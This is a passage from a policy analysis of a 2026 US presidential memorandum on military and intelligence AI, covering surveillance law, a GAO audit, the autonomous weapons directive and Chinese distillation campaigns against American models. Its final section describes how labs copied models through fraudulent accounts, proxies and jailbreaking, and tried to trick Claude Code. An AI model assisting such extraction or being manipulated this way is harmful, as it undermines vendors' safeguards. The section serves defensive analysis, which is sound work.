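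In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government generally needs a warrant to obtain a person's past location records from a phone company. It did not decide whether the government may buy similar records from a data broker without one. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden in 2021 that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for such purchases, but privacy advocates disagree. If the agency is right, the analyst's search may well be lawful and NSPM-11 permits it, but if the advocates are right, the search violates both the Constitution and the memorandum.

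Lawyers in the agency and the Justice Department are the first to choose between these readings. They work for the same president as the analyst and often give their advice in secret. A court could overrule them, but only if somebody with the right to sue finds out. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was about to intercept their communications. People whose location records an agency has quietly bought face the same difficulty. Executive branch lawyers may therefore decide in practice, for long periods, what counts as "unlawful".

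Biden's rule depended on the same lawyers, and the word "solely" left them a loophole. An agency that also suspected some protesters of vandalism could say it was tracking them because of the suspected vandalism. But the rule prohibited a recognizable kind of conduct, even where the law on gathering the data was unclear. An inspector general could have checked the analyst's stated purpose without first deciding what *Carpenter* means.

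NSM-25 also contained a plan to reduce the uncertainty. It ordered the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to review their rules on models trained on Americans' personal information or commercially available data. It also ordered the Justice Department to write guidance on the constitutional questions that arise when intelligence agencies buy and use AI. Trump rescinded both orders without replacing them. Nguyen thinks the deeper unresolved question in the Anthropic dispute is whether the AI company, the executive branch, the courts or Congress gets to draw the line.

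NSPM-11 twice mentions the privacy of "American citizens". EPIC objects that constitutional rights and privacy protections also cover noncitizens who count as "U.S. persons", a legal category that includes permanent residents. EPIC is correct about the law, and a careless reader could take the memorandum's phrase as permission to ignore permanent residents. The objection applies less to the surveillance ban, which does not mention citizenship. A presidential memorandum also cannot take away constitutional or statutory rights.

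### Guardrails removed, or mostly continuity

EPIC argues that NSPM-11 removes guardrails, mainly because Biden's framework prohibited certain uses, required extra scrutiny of others and set minimum practices, while Trump's memorandum "provides no such framework". Horowitz, who helped write the Biden-era policies, told Breaking Defense that, looking past the rhetoric, there was "a lot more continuity here than change". Shanahan said, "I don't see it as a dramatic break", and approved of the memorandum's emphasis on testing, steerability and controllability.

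The table supports EPIC's claim on civil liberties. Most of the specific prohibitions are gone, along with the protection for whistleblowers and the work on purchased data. Presidential directives no longer specify whether AI may infer a detainee's emotions or decide an asylum claim. EPIC's claim is weaker on the minimum practices, because Trump ordered a policy that could restore most of them, and would do so if it stays close to M-25-21.

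Horowitz and Shanahan make a stronger case about testing and command. Both presidents wanted wide adoption, tested systems, human responsibility and yearly updates. Shanahan's examples all come from the assurance pillar, and Horowitz's main example is the accountability of commanders. Neither addresses the ban on inferring religion from biometrics or the missing nuclear rule. They compare the parts of the two memoranda that matter most to military planners, while EPIC focuses on the parts that most affect people under surveillance.

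The continuity reassured neither former official. Shanahan warned that "speed without proper test and evaluation is a catastrophe waiting to happen". Horowitz doubted that anyone would trust this White House to carry out a policy that stresses responsible AI, and argued that accountability works only if the people enforcing it respect checks and balances. His doubt strengthens EPIC's case, because an inspector or a subordinate can cite a specific prohibition, while a general duty to respect civil liberties depends much more on the good faith of the person in charge.

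Judging by the texts alone, EPIC is more accurate about what an agency may do to people, while Horowitz and Shanahan are more accurate about how it should test and supervise its systems. How much the change matters in practice also depends on how well agencies followed such rules while they had them.

### GAO's audit of responsible AI at the Pentagon

GAO's October 2026 audit provides some evidence on that point, though it covers the Pentagon's own commitments rather than Biden's framework. In May 2021 the deputy defense secretary set out six "tenets" for responsible AI, on subjects such as oversight, requirements, workforce and the trust of the troops who use it. Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, told NPR that the tenets are a memo, not a formal department instruction, but that the department had signaled its staff should carry them out (NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible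 AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026)).

GAO surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists the ten as the five military services, two intelligence agencies, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. The projects included software that recognizes targets automatically, processes surveillance or helps with tactical decisions. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that the survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025. NSM-25 was still in force then, so the survey cannot measure any effect of NSPM-11.

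Six of the ten respondents said their offices had identified risks in using the system in operations. Assessments are meant to find risks, so this is not a bad result in itself. The four offices that had identified none may deserve more attention, unless their projects were too new to have been examined.

Four respondents said their projects' requirements, the Pentagon's formal statement of what a system must do, were not aligned with the responsible AI tenets. If requirements omit the tenets, contractors have little reason to build for them and testers have no standard to apply. Seven respondents expected someone to continuously monitor the system's output after deployment, but three did not know whether anyone would. The early stage of some projects may partly explain this uncertainty, but by that summer the Biden framework was supposed to require regular monitoring of every high-impact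 use.

Other results were better. All ten had taken at least one step toward the governance tenet. Nine had set up or begun to set up oversight bodies in their guidance, and seven had done the same for oversight activities. Some obstacles were practical. The Marine Corps could not get the responsible AI tools in its classified environment, and the Air Force complained that it could learn too little about the data and algorithms behind vendors' proprietary models.

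Ten projects are a small sample. The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, and officials thought the true number was higher. GAO cautioned that the survey results do not show how common these problems are across the department.

GAO's findings about the central office do not depend on the sample. The division that promotes responsible AI had permission to fill ten posts, including one for an AI ethicist, but had filled three by February 2026. CDAO officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during the office's reorganization. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were unfinished.

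The council that brings the Pentagon's components together on AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Four components told GAO that they had problems during those months that the council could have helped with. Air Force officials, for instance, were building their own oversight structure and had trouble finding out how others had done it.

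The lapse began under Biden, and most of the shortfall predates NSPM-11, so Trump's memorandum did not cause it. The audit also suggests that EPIC's comparison makes the earlier period look somewhat better than it was. The military left comparable commitments half finished, so it had probably not put all of Biden's safeguards into practice. But the accountability pillar leaves compliance to commanders and agency heads, who need expert staff to advise them, and survey respondents told GAO that more access to such experts would help.

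GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter, with defined duties and a meeting schedule, and deal with the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed by email to both recommendations. A GAO representative told NPR that the Pentagon had not carried out either one by 22 October.

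## The order to rewrite the autonomous weapons directive

Trump told Hegseth to update Directive 3000.09, the first US policy on autonomy in weapons, which Ashton Carter issued in November 2012 as deputy defense secretary. Kathleen Hicks, who held the same office under Biden, approved the latest public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), on 25 January 2023. Horowitz, who led the revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) it was "not a major policy change". The directive grew from 15 pages to 24, mostly through clarifications, a flow chart, a new working group and a list of ethical principles, but Breaking Defense found no major new limits on developing such weapons.

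The directive covers lethal and non-lethal weapons from design to use in combat. It does not cover cyber weapons, mines, unarmed drones, or munitions that an operator guides by hand.

### Who selects the target

| Type of weapon | What it does | Example | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Engages only targets that an operator has selected | A drone that keeps chasing a tank its pilot chose after the radio link fails | No |
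| Operator-supervised autonomous | Selects and engages targets itself, while an operator can stop it | A ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles while a sailor watches | Yes, except for some defensive uses |
| Autonomous without supervision | Selects and engages targets with no further intervention after activation | A drone that hunts for enemy radars by itself | Yes, except for some non-lethal uses |

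A supervised weapon still counts as autonomous, because it does not wait for permission to fire.

A weapon can count as semi-autonomous if its operator selects a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks or flight of aircraft, rather than each target individually. Selecting a type of target, such as one model of tank, is not enough. An officer who sends a drone after six tanks on a certain ridge has selected the targets, but if the order is to attack any tank of that model in the valley, the drone selects them.

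The classification also depends on intent, so the same hardware can fall into either category. Noah Tan, in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, gives the example of the defense company Anduril's Altius drones, which can recognize and track targets and hunt as a swarm. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must approve each strike, so the military reportedly uses them as semi-autonomous weapons. A drone with an added mode intended for autonomous attack would need the senior review, even if units rarely used that mode.

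AI is not part of these definitions. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, circles for up to nine hours, compares the radar signals it detects with a stored library, and dives at the source when one matches. It does this without machine learning, as Gregory Allen pointed out in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

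### Human judgment and the "human in the loop"

The directive requires that the people who command or operate a weapon be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" over its use of force. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves each attack, though many people believe it does one or the other.

The directive does not define "appropriate". Tan writes that in 2016 the US mission to the United Nations described the wording as deliberately vague because the right level of human judgment depends on the setting. A ship's crew may have seconds to stop a salvo of missiles, while officers planning an attack on a bridge may have days. Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, quoted in a legal commentary by Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) in *The NDAA*, reads the standard as requiring people to decide how, when, where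 and why to use a weapon, but not to control it manually. Under her reading, a person could assess the battlefield and launch a weapon that then operates by itself.

Senior officers have made the same mistake. Allen cites an Army colonel in charge of requirements for counter-drone weapons, who said in 2021 that Pentagon policy required a human to authorize each engagement. General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, said much the same two months later. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon official as saying in June 2026 that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop", though the directive does not use that phrase.

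The official may have been describing current practice. Tan knows of no report that the United States has fielded a fully autonomous offensive weapon, and thinks the natural reading of the directive is that none is currently authorized. But the directive lets officials approve such weapons, so its text cannot show whether they have done so. Allen wrote in 2022 that no part of the Pentagon had ever applied for the review. The next year, officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through it, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). A vendor is mistaken if it accepts "any lawful use" because it believes Pentagon policy requires a person in every decision to fire. Anthropic's exception for autonomous weapons would have ruled out something the directive permits.

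### The senior review and its exemptions

A weapon that needs the senior review must pass it twice. Before formal development, three officials must approve it: the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael. The second review comes before fielding, meaning operational use rather than tests or exercises, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes Michael's place. A working group that includes members from the Pentagon's legal, testing and AI offices supports the officials.

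The directive exempts four groups of weapons:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode intended for autonomous use
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles, ships and aircraft with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks, and that select only equipment as targets
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations, with the same limit on targets
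- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, for example by jamming it

These weapons still go through ordinary testing and legal review. Officials must also document why a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding. The exemptions matter most for defense against drones. An approaching drone is equipment, so a supervised gun that protects a base from a swarm needs no senior review. Allen's colonel thought the policy forbade a kind of autonomy that it expressly exempts.

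### A loitering drone under review

A hypothetical Army drone can circle over a battlefield for two hours, recognize tanks with a camera and a trained model, and dive onto one. A brigade marks a square on the map, ten kilometers on each side, and instructs the drone to attack any tank of a certain type inside it. Enemy jamming cuts the radio link soon after launch.

The reviewers would first have to classify the drone. The brigade chose the place, time and type of target, but not a particular tank or formation, so the drone is autonomous. It attacks instead of defending, and it uses lethal force, so no exemption applies.

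Before development, Michael and the other two officials would check whether the design allows enough human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. The Army would have to show, for instance, how the drone distinguishes a tank from a tractor. The drone must also finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or request input from an operator. Since jamming makes it impossible to reach an operator, the drone would need a safe way to break off. The officials would also want a test plan, protection against hacking and tampering, and a preliminary legal review.

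Before fielding the drone, the Army would have to provide test results from realistic conditions, including an enemy who uses decoys, and prove that engineers can reprogram the drone quickly if it doesn't work as intended. Operators would need training and clear controls for switching its functions on and off. The Army would also have to set up monitoring for changes in the battlefield or the incoming data that could cause failures. The directive defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission.

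The approval covers only a drone that is roughly the same as the one officials reviewed. Allen had asked in 2022 whether each retraining of a model would restart the process, which could make the review an insurmountable barrier. Under the 2023 text, the Army needs a new review only if changes to the algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected countermeasures are large enough to put the weapon outside the earlier approval. Retraining the model on pictures of new camouflage would probably not require a new review, but sending the drone into cities to hunt trucks probably would.

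A new definition would change the result at the first step. Suppose Hegseth let a "specific target group" include all tanks of one model within a marked area and a set time. The brigade would then have selected the targets by drawing the square, and the same drone would count as semi-autonomous. The Army would still test it and lawyers would still examine it, but it would skip both senior reviews, so no under secretary would have to sign.

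### Waivers and the duty to tell Congress

In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials who take part in the senior reviews may ask the deputy defense secretary to waive the reviews. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver. A waiver removes only the senior reviews. The standard of human judgment still applies, as do the separate duties to test weapons and check their legality.

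Congress has gradually demanded more information about autonomous weapons through the annual defense authorization acts, according to Basumallik and colleagues. The 2024 act requires the Pentagon to brief the congressional defense committees within 30 days of changing the directive. The 2025 act requires yearly reports, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Section 1061 of the 2026 act also requires written notice within 30 days of any waiver. The notice must describe the weapon, the reason for the waiver and how long officials expect it to last. It must be unclassified, though the Pentagon may attach a classified annex.

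Because the notice comes afterward, a unit could use the weapon in combat before Congress learns of it. Basumallik and colleagues also note that the Pentagon does not have to report when it extends a waiver beyond the expected period, and suggest that Congress require this. Changing the definition would create a larger gap in reporting. If a new definition classed the loitering drone as semi-autonomous, the drone would need no waiver, so section 1061 would not apply, and the yearly reports might leave it out too. The committees would hear about the new definition in a briefing, but they would have to work out which weapons it exempted from review.

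### Section 3(a) and the proposals for a rewrite

Section 3(a) of the memorandum gives Hegseth 90 days to update the directive and requires a review every year after that. Plans for an update predated the memorandum, according to Horowitz, but the yearly review is new. The Pentagon had left the 2012 version largely unchanged for a decade. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that any policy on this technology may be outdated six months later. But a weapon that takes five years to develop could face several sets of rules before the military fields it.

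Trump did not specify what the new text should contain, but he wanted consistency with the memorandum's four pillars and "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. The pillars call for agencies to remove unnecessary barriers and also to test rigorously, so Hegseth could cite the memorandum in support of either a looser directive or a stricter one. The office of Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine veteran, quoted the phrase about barriers as if it were the purpose of the update, but the phrase comes from the adoption pillar and applies to the directive only indirectly.

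Shanahan told Breaking Defense that three months is enough for modest changes, but that a sweeping overhaul would be hard to do properly that quickly. He thought the passages on AI needed updating because officials wrote them just after ChatGPT appeared. He expected technology companies to watch nervously to see whether the revision was reasonable.

Tan also wants an update rather than an overhaul, mainly to clarify how tightly the definition limits a specific target group. In his example, aerial reconnaissance spots a formation of tanks and a brigade launches a swarm of drones at it. The swarm arrives 20 minutes or more after the sighting, when the tanks have already scattered to take cover. It is unclear whether the drones may then search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. If they may, software decides which tanks count as part of the group, and it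 becomes unclear who is responsible if the swarm hits an unlawful target. This is the most useful of the proposals, because the answer determines whether a whole class of weapons needs senior review. A sentence or two could settle the question within the deadline. Tan also asks where AI agents that plan operations and propose attacks would fall in the Pentagon's categories.

Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande would go further. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, they argue that officials still look for autonomy in the drone or missile, although the software that commands it may be making the decision. A program on a server could choose the tank and send the loitering drone to it. The drone would be following instructions, but no person would have selected the target. They would therefore define an autonomous weapon system as any "agent", in a munition or in software, that can select and engage targets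 without further human intervention.

The example shows a gap, but they extend the scope to any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill. That could include a program that only schedules reconnaissance flights, and three of the Pentagon's most senior officials can't review every such program. Their narrower definition works better, but it would not cover software that recommends targets for people to approve, which is how the military reportedly used Claude in the war with Iran. NOTUS reports that such use came under scrutiny after US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school, reportedly because of outdated data, but it does not establish that a model chose the target.

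### The case for faster approval

Bondar and Mande also want the military to start experimenting with autonomy now, in its own exercises, and warn that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture". They overstate the competition when they write that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Earlier they write that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy in a drone, though Russia has come closest with its V2U. But their proposal for exercises does not depend on the claim about Russia, and it needs little change to the directive, which does not count exercises as fielding.

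Hegseth has pushed for speed in drone policy generally. In a mid-2026 Department of War memo, *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*, he wrote that the United States "has been slow to field these capabilities at scale". On 28 September he ordered officials who approve counter-drone weapons to treat delay as an operational risk, according to *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026). He also wanted a single process to clear tested systems for use on Pentagon networks in days or weeks instead of months.

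A corrected version of that order, dated 5 November, requires officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force that coordinates those weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that completed legal reviews now also go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser instead of a deputy general counsel. The Pentagon did not explain the change.

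These orders do not amend Directive 3000.09, and many of the weapons they cover are probably exempt from its senior review. But they suggest how Hegseth might approach a rewrite. Delay is dangerous when drones are flying over American bases. However, an official who must report every refusal but no approvals has a reason to approve, and a mistaken approval matters more for a weapon that hunts tanks than for one that jams small drones.

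Gallego set out the opposing case in a letter to Hegseth on 12 June, reported in DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). He warned that weaker safeguards could lead to autonomous weapons attacking American troops, allies or civilians. Host countries might then restrict or close American bases, which would give an adversary a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident. He asked for answers by 26 June, including whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. The week after he sent the letter, he told NOTUS he had received no reply.

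The Pentagon doesn't disclose which weapons have gone through the senior review, so it is hard to tell how much time the review adds. If Allen is right that nobody had applied by 2022, the review had not delayed any applications by then. It may have discouraged some, since, according to Lawfare, some Pentagon leaders mistook the process for a de facto barricade because its scope and purpose were unclear. Clearer definitions and an early answer from the working group might therefore save more time than dropping safeguards. Testing may cause longer delays than the review. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut the office that oversees operational testing by two-thirds.

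### Status in December 2026

The Pentagon had not published a revised directive by early December. Hegseth may have missed the 3 September deadline, or he may have issued a new version without releasing it. Withholding it would differ from 2023, when the Pentagon cleared the directive for public release and Horowitz briefed reporters the same day. If Hegseth signed a revision on the last permitted day, the Pentagon had to brief the defense committees by early October, but not in public. The 2023 version remains in force unless he replaced it privately.

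### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September, in a speech at the Marine base in Quantico, Virginia, Hegseth announced a separate change, a new headquarters for drones and robots called the Autonomous Warfare Command. A four-star officer would lead it (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). Hegseth argued that war was changing too fast for the military's way of buying equipment. The headquarters would be the military's twelfth combatant command, according to *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026). Two weeks later, Hegseth said each armed service would also set up its own component (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

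The plan had grown quickly. The Pentagon created the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in late 2025 with $225 million, and the 2027 budget request included about $54 billion for it. In April, Hegseth told Congress to expect only a "sub-unified" command, which would be part of an existing command.

A team called Project Agincourt is setting up the command under Owen West, a Marine veteran and former Goldman Sachs trader. The command is to have an initial capability by 1 October 2027, according to a 30 November memo obtained by Vincent (2026) for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The team was to send guidance to the forces by 4 December, confer with Congress on the command's powers by 31 December, and have a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027. A new combatant command needs authorization in law, but the memo provides that if Congress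 does not act, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary". A more limited version could therefore start without new legislation.

The command will probably increase demand for weapons that need senior review. Bondar and Mande report that a single drone strike in Ukraine typically takes three to six people, and a force that wants very large numbers of drones cannot staff them at that rate. Drones that select their own targets would need fewer people.

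Directive 3000.09 already applies to every part of the Pentagon, so it will cover the new command too. But it makes the service secretaries, the head of Special Operations Command and the directors of defense agencies responsible for submitting weapons to the review. Hegseth wants the new command to have "service-like authorities", which could include developing weapons of its own. If the command does develop weapons, a revised directive should give its commander the same duty.

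## Measures against Chinese copying of American models by distillation

In section 4(c) of NSPM-11, Trump ordered four officials to help American companies protect their most advanced AI, "including from malicious distillation attacks". Distillation means asking a model a very large number of questions and training another model on the answers so that it acquires the first model's abilities. This can be done without stealing the first model's weights.

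### How distillation works

Suppose a company wants its mediocre translation model to match a much better one that a competitor sells as an online service. The company first chooses prompts that cover the skill, perhaps 200,000 radio messages in many dialects, and sends them to the competitor's model, the "teacher". It saves the responses and removes refusals, duplicates and translations that fail a check against human work. It then trains its own model, the "student", on the remaining messages and their translations. If the prompts were varied enough, the student also gets better at translating messages the teacher never saw.

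The training step depends on how much of the teacher's output the company can see. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Let T(w) be the teacher's probability for token w, and S(w) the student's. If the company can see all the teacher's probabilities, it adjusts the student's weights to reduce

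L = −Σ T(w) log S(w)

where the sum covers the whole vocabulary. This quantity, the cross-entropy, is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. If the company sees only text, it knows which token the teacher wrote but not how likely the others were. Calling that token a, the company reduces

L = −log S(a)

In both cases it adds up L over every token of every answer.

Suppose that after "The tanks are moving", the teacher gives "north" a probability of 70%, "south" 20% and "east" 10%. A company that sees the probabilities gets all three numbers from one query, while one that sees only text reads "north" and trains its model to make "north" more likely. If the second company repeated the query many times and the teacher picked words according to these probabilities, "south" would appear in about a fifth of the answers, and the second formula would average out to the first.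 A company can therefore copy from text alone, but it needs many more queries to get the same information.

Companies that copy a commercial model usually have only its text to work with, because the service returns an answer and at most the probabilities of a few likely tokens. Calculating the probabilities of all tokens requires the model's weights. The first formula is therefore mainly useful to a company that is shrinking its own model or learning from an open-weight one.

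A lab copying a stronger model can also use it to grade answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported that the Chinese lab DeepSeek had Claude score answers against a set of criteria. A lab can use such scores to reward its own model for good answers, without training it on anything Claude wrote.

### Permitted and malicious distillation

AI companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and nobody objects. The memorandum does not define "malicious". *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report by the think tank SCSP, distinguishes acceptable from adversarial distillation by whether it is authorized. The report focuses on systematic copying of a competitor's abilities by deception or by getting around access controls. Distillation by a Chinese lab that opens Claude accounts under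 false names is clearly unauthorized, since Anthropic does not sell Claude in China.

Other cases are less clear. A lab might buy records of other people's conversations with a model and never contact the vendor. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) considers this harder to stop than direct attacks. An American startup that trains a rival model through its own paid account may break the terms of service, but it deceives nobody. The law did not settle the matter either, as US export controls in June 2026 did not cover unauthorized distillation at scale, which Osmonbekov (2026) pointed out in Fortune.

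Distillation became a national security issue partly because a copied model may lack the original's safeguards against helping with bioweapons or cyberattacks. Anthropic argues that a copy is unlikely to keep these safeguards, and that Chinese military and intelligence agencies could then use it. SCSP found documented state use of models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, but only indirect ties for two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and Moonshot AI.

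### The evidence for Chinese campaigns

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all disclosed distillation attempts in February 2026. OpenAI told members of a House committee on China that it had seen signs of "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek" to distill American models by new, disguised methods, according to Defense One (2026). Google described an attack that used 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, Lawfare reported. Anthropic, which gave the most detail, counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and attributed them to three companies.

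| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Abilities it wanted | How Anthropic traced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, and censorship-safe answers to political questions | Accounts with synchronized traffic and shared payment methods; request data that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, tool use and computer vision | Request data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
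| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by AI agents | Request data and infrastructure; timing that matched MiniMax's public product plans |

The evidence is strongest against MiniMax. Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new version of Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that version within 24 hours. An ordinary customer might switch as quickly, but would not spread millions of requests over false accounts. For DeepSeek and Moonshot, there is better evidence that their staff used the accounts than of what the companies did with Claude's answers.

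The White House made its own accusation on 23 April, in a memorandum called NSTM-4. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that foreign entities "principally based in China" were running deliberate, industrial-scale distillation campaigns, as AP (2026) reported. He named no companies. In a post on X, he said the campaigns used jailbreaking techniques and tens of thousands of proxies, which disguise where requests come from. He promised the government would share information with American companies, help them work out defenses and "explore a range of measures" against those responsible. The memo came three weeks before a planned summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*. On 24 April, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot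 and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message.

On 10 June Anthropic accused a fourth company, Alibaba, in a letter seen by Reuters. It wrote that operators affiliated with Alibaba had held more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. The campaign allegedly ran from 22 April, the day before the White House memo, to 5 June, six weeks after it. If Anthropic is right, this supports Lawfare's doubt that the White House plan would worry Chinese labs.

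The broadest accusation is in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory of 8 September. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and thought the Chinese government was probably aware of their campaigns. They listed the models each company had copied and the skills it sought. They also wrote that MiniMax had tried to trick Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, into believing it was a MiniMax product.

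Some details in these lists are wrong or weak. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek copied a dozen models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in August and September 2025, after that period and long after R1's release early that year. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions, but the claim as written cannot be correct. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away, so Moonshot needed no false account to learn from it. These problems don't undermine Anthropic's account data, but they suggest that the agencies assembled the advisory carelessly.

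### Replies from China

China's Commerce Ministry responded on 9 September. It called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use. It promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. Chen and Li (2026) added in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times, that the advisory offered no evidence. They also cited the ministry's claim in July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

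That last charge may well be true, but it does not show a double standard, because Chinese labs publish the weights of many of their models under permissive licenses and an American company can learn from those models without deceiving anyone. The complaint about evidence is stronger, because the counts of exchanges come from the companies that say they were copied, and outsiders can't check them without the companies' logs. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the matter and has long supported export controls on China.

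Alibaba did not immediately comment to Reuters and had not answered the Global Times when *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) appeared. The article quotes Tian Feng, a former research director at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who thought Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" behind it. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai similarly treats the accusations as grounds for a new round of technology controls. It is unclear whether DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax have replied publicly.

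### What the memorandum orders

NSPM-11 never names China, referring only to "adversaries", "competitors" and foreign AI. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* describes the Chinese campaigns from the April accusation as the "explicit concern" of the distillation clause. The link is very likely but not explicit. The evidence for it is NSTM-4, which Kratsios issued about the same practice six weeks before NSPM-11, and the later advisory from the NSA, the agency through which section 4(c) operates.

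The section 4(c) partnerships with "willing" companies, due by 3 October, run through the NSA's AI Security Center. Threat intelligence and joint research that companies cannot do alone are probably the most useful forms of help against distillation. An intelligence agency may be able to learn who runs a network of false accounts, while a company sees only the requests those accounts send. The partnerships also cover theft of weights and the physical security of data centers. The memorandum sets no penalty for foreign labs that copy American models.

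In section 4(e), Trump told the Director of National Intelligence to prioritize collecting and analyzing information on foreign AI that threatens US security, economic security or competitiveness. This includes chips, cloud services, models, their uses and the policies that govern them. Under the secretary of state's strategy for allies, the US is meant to share these findings with them, where appropriate, and work with them to address the threats.

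American officials need allies' help to shut down the many resellers and proxies used for distillation that operate outside China. But section 4(e) is worded broadly enough to cover allies as targets too. For example, a European rule that made American models harder to sell would be a foreign AI policy, and an analyst could call it a threat to competitiveness.

### Defenses and what they cost honest users

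Identity checks are the most obvious defense. Anthropic has tightened them for education accounts, security research programs and startups, the routes that copiers abused most often. This means honest students and founders have to supply more documents and wait longer. The checks also do little to stop resellers, who open the accounts themselves. 안 (2026), in a ZDNet Korea column, describes an office building in Beijing's Haidian district where six of about thirty tenants sell access to Claude and other American models. The going price is about a tenth of the official price.

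Many of these customers are probably programmers who just want to use Claude. As SCSP notes, using a reseller does not prove that a customer is distilling. One network that Anthropic found ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed copying with unrelated requests. When Anthropic bans an account, the network replaces it.

Limits on each account's usage offer less protection against distillation than they seem to. The campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba lasted 45 days and averaged about 640,000 exchanges a day, but each account averaged only 26 a day. Many programmers exceed that with Claude in a morning. A limit low enough to stop such a campaign would make the product useless to its best customers, and the copier could respond by opening more accounts.

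Vendors can instead look for patterns across accounts. Anthropic looks for variations of one prompt that arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. The NSA, CISA and FBI suggest watching for new accounts that use their full allowance immediately, and for single subscriptions with as much traffic as a whole company. These signs are better than a fixed limit, but legitimate work can show some of them too, such as when a translation agency runs an archive of similar letters through a model.

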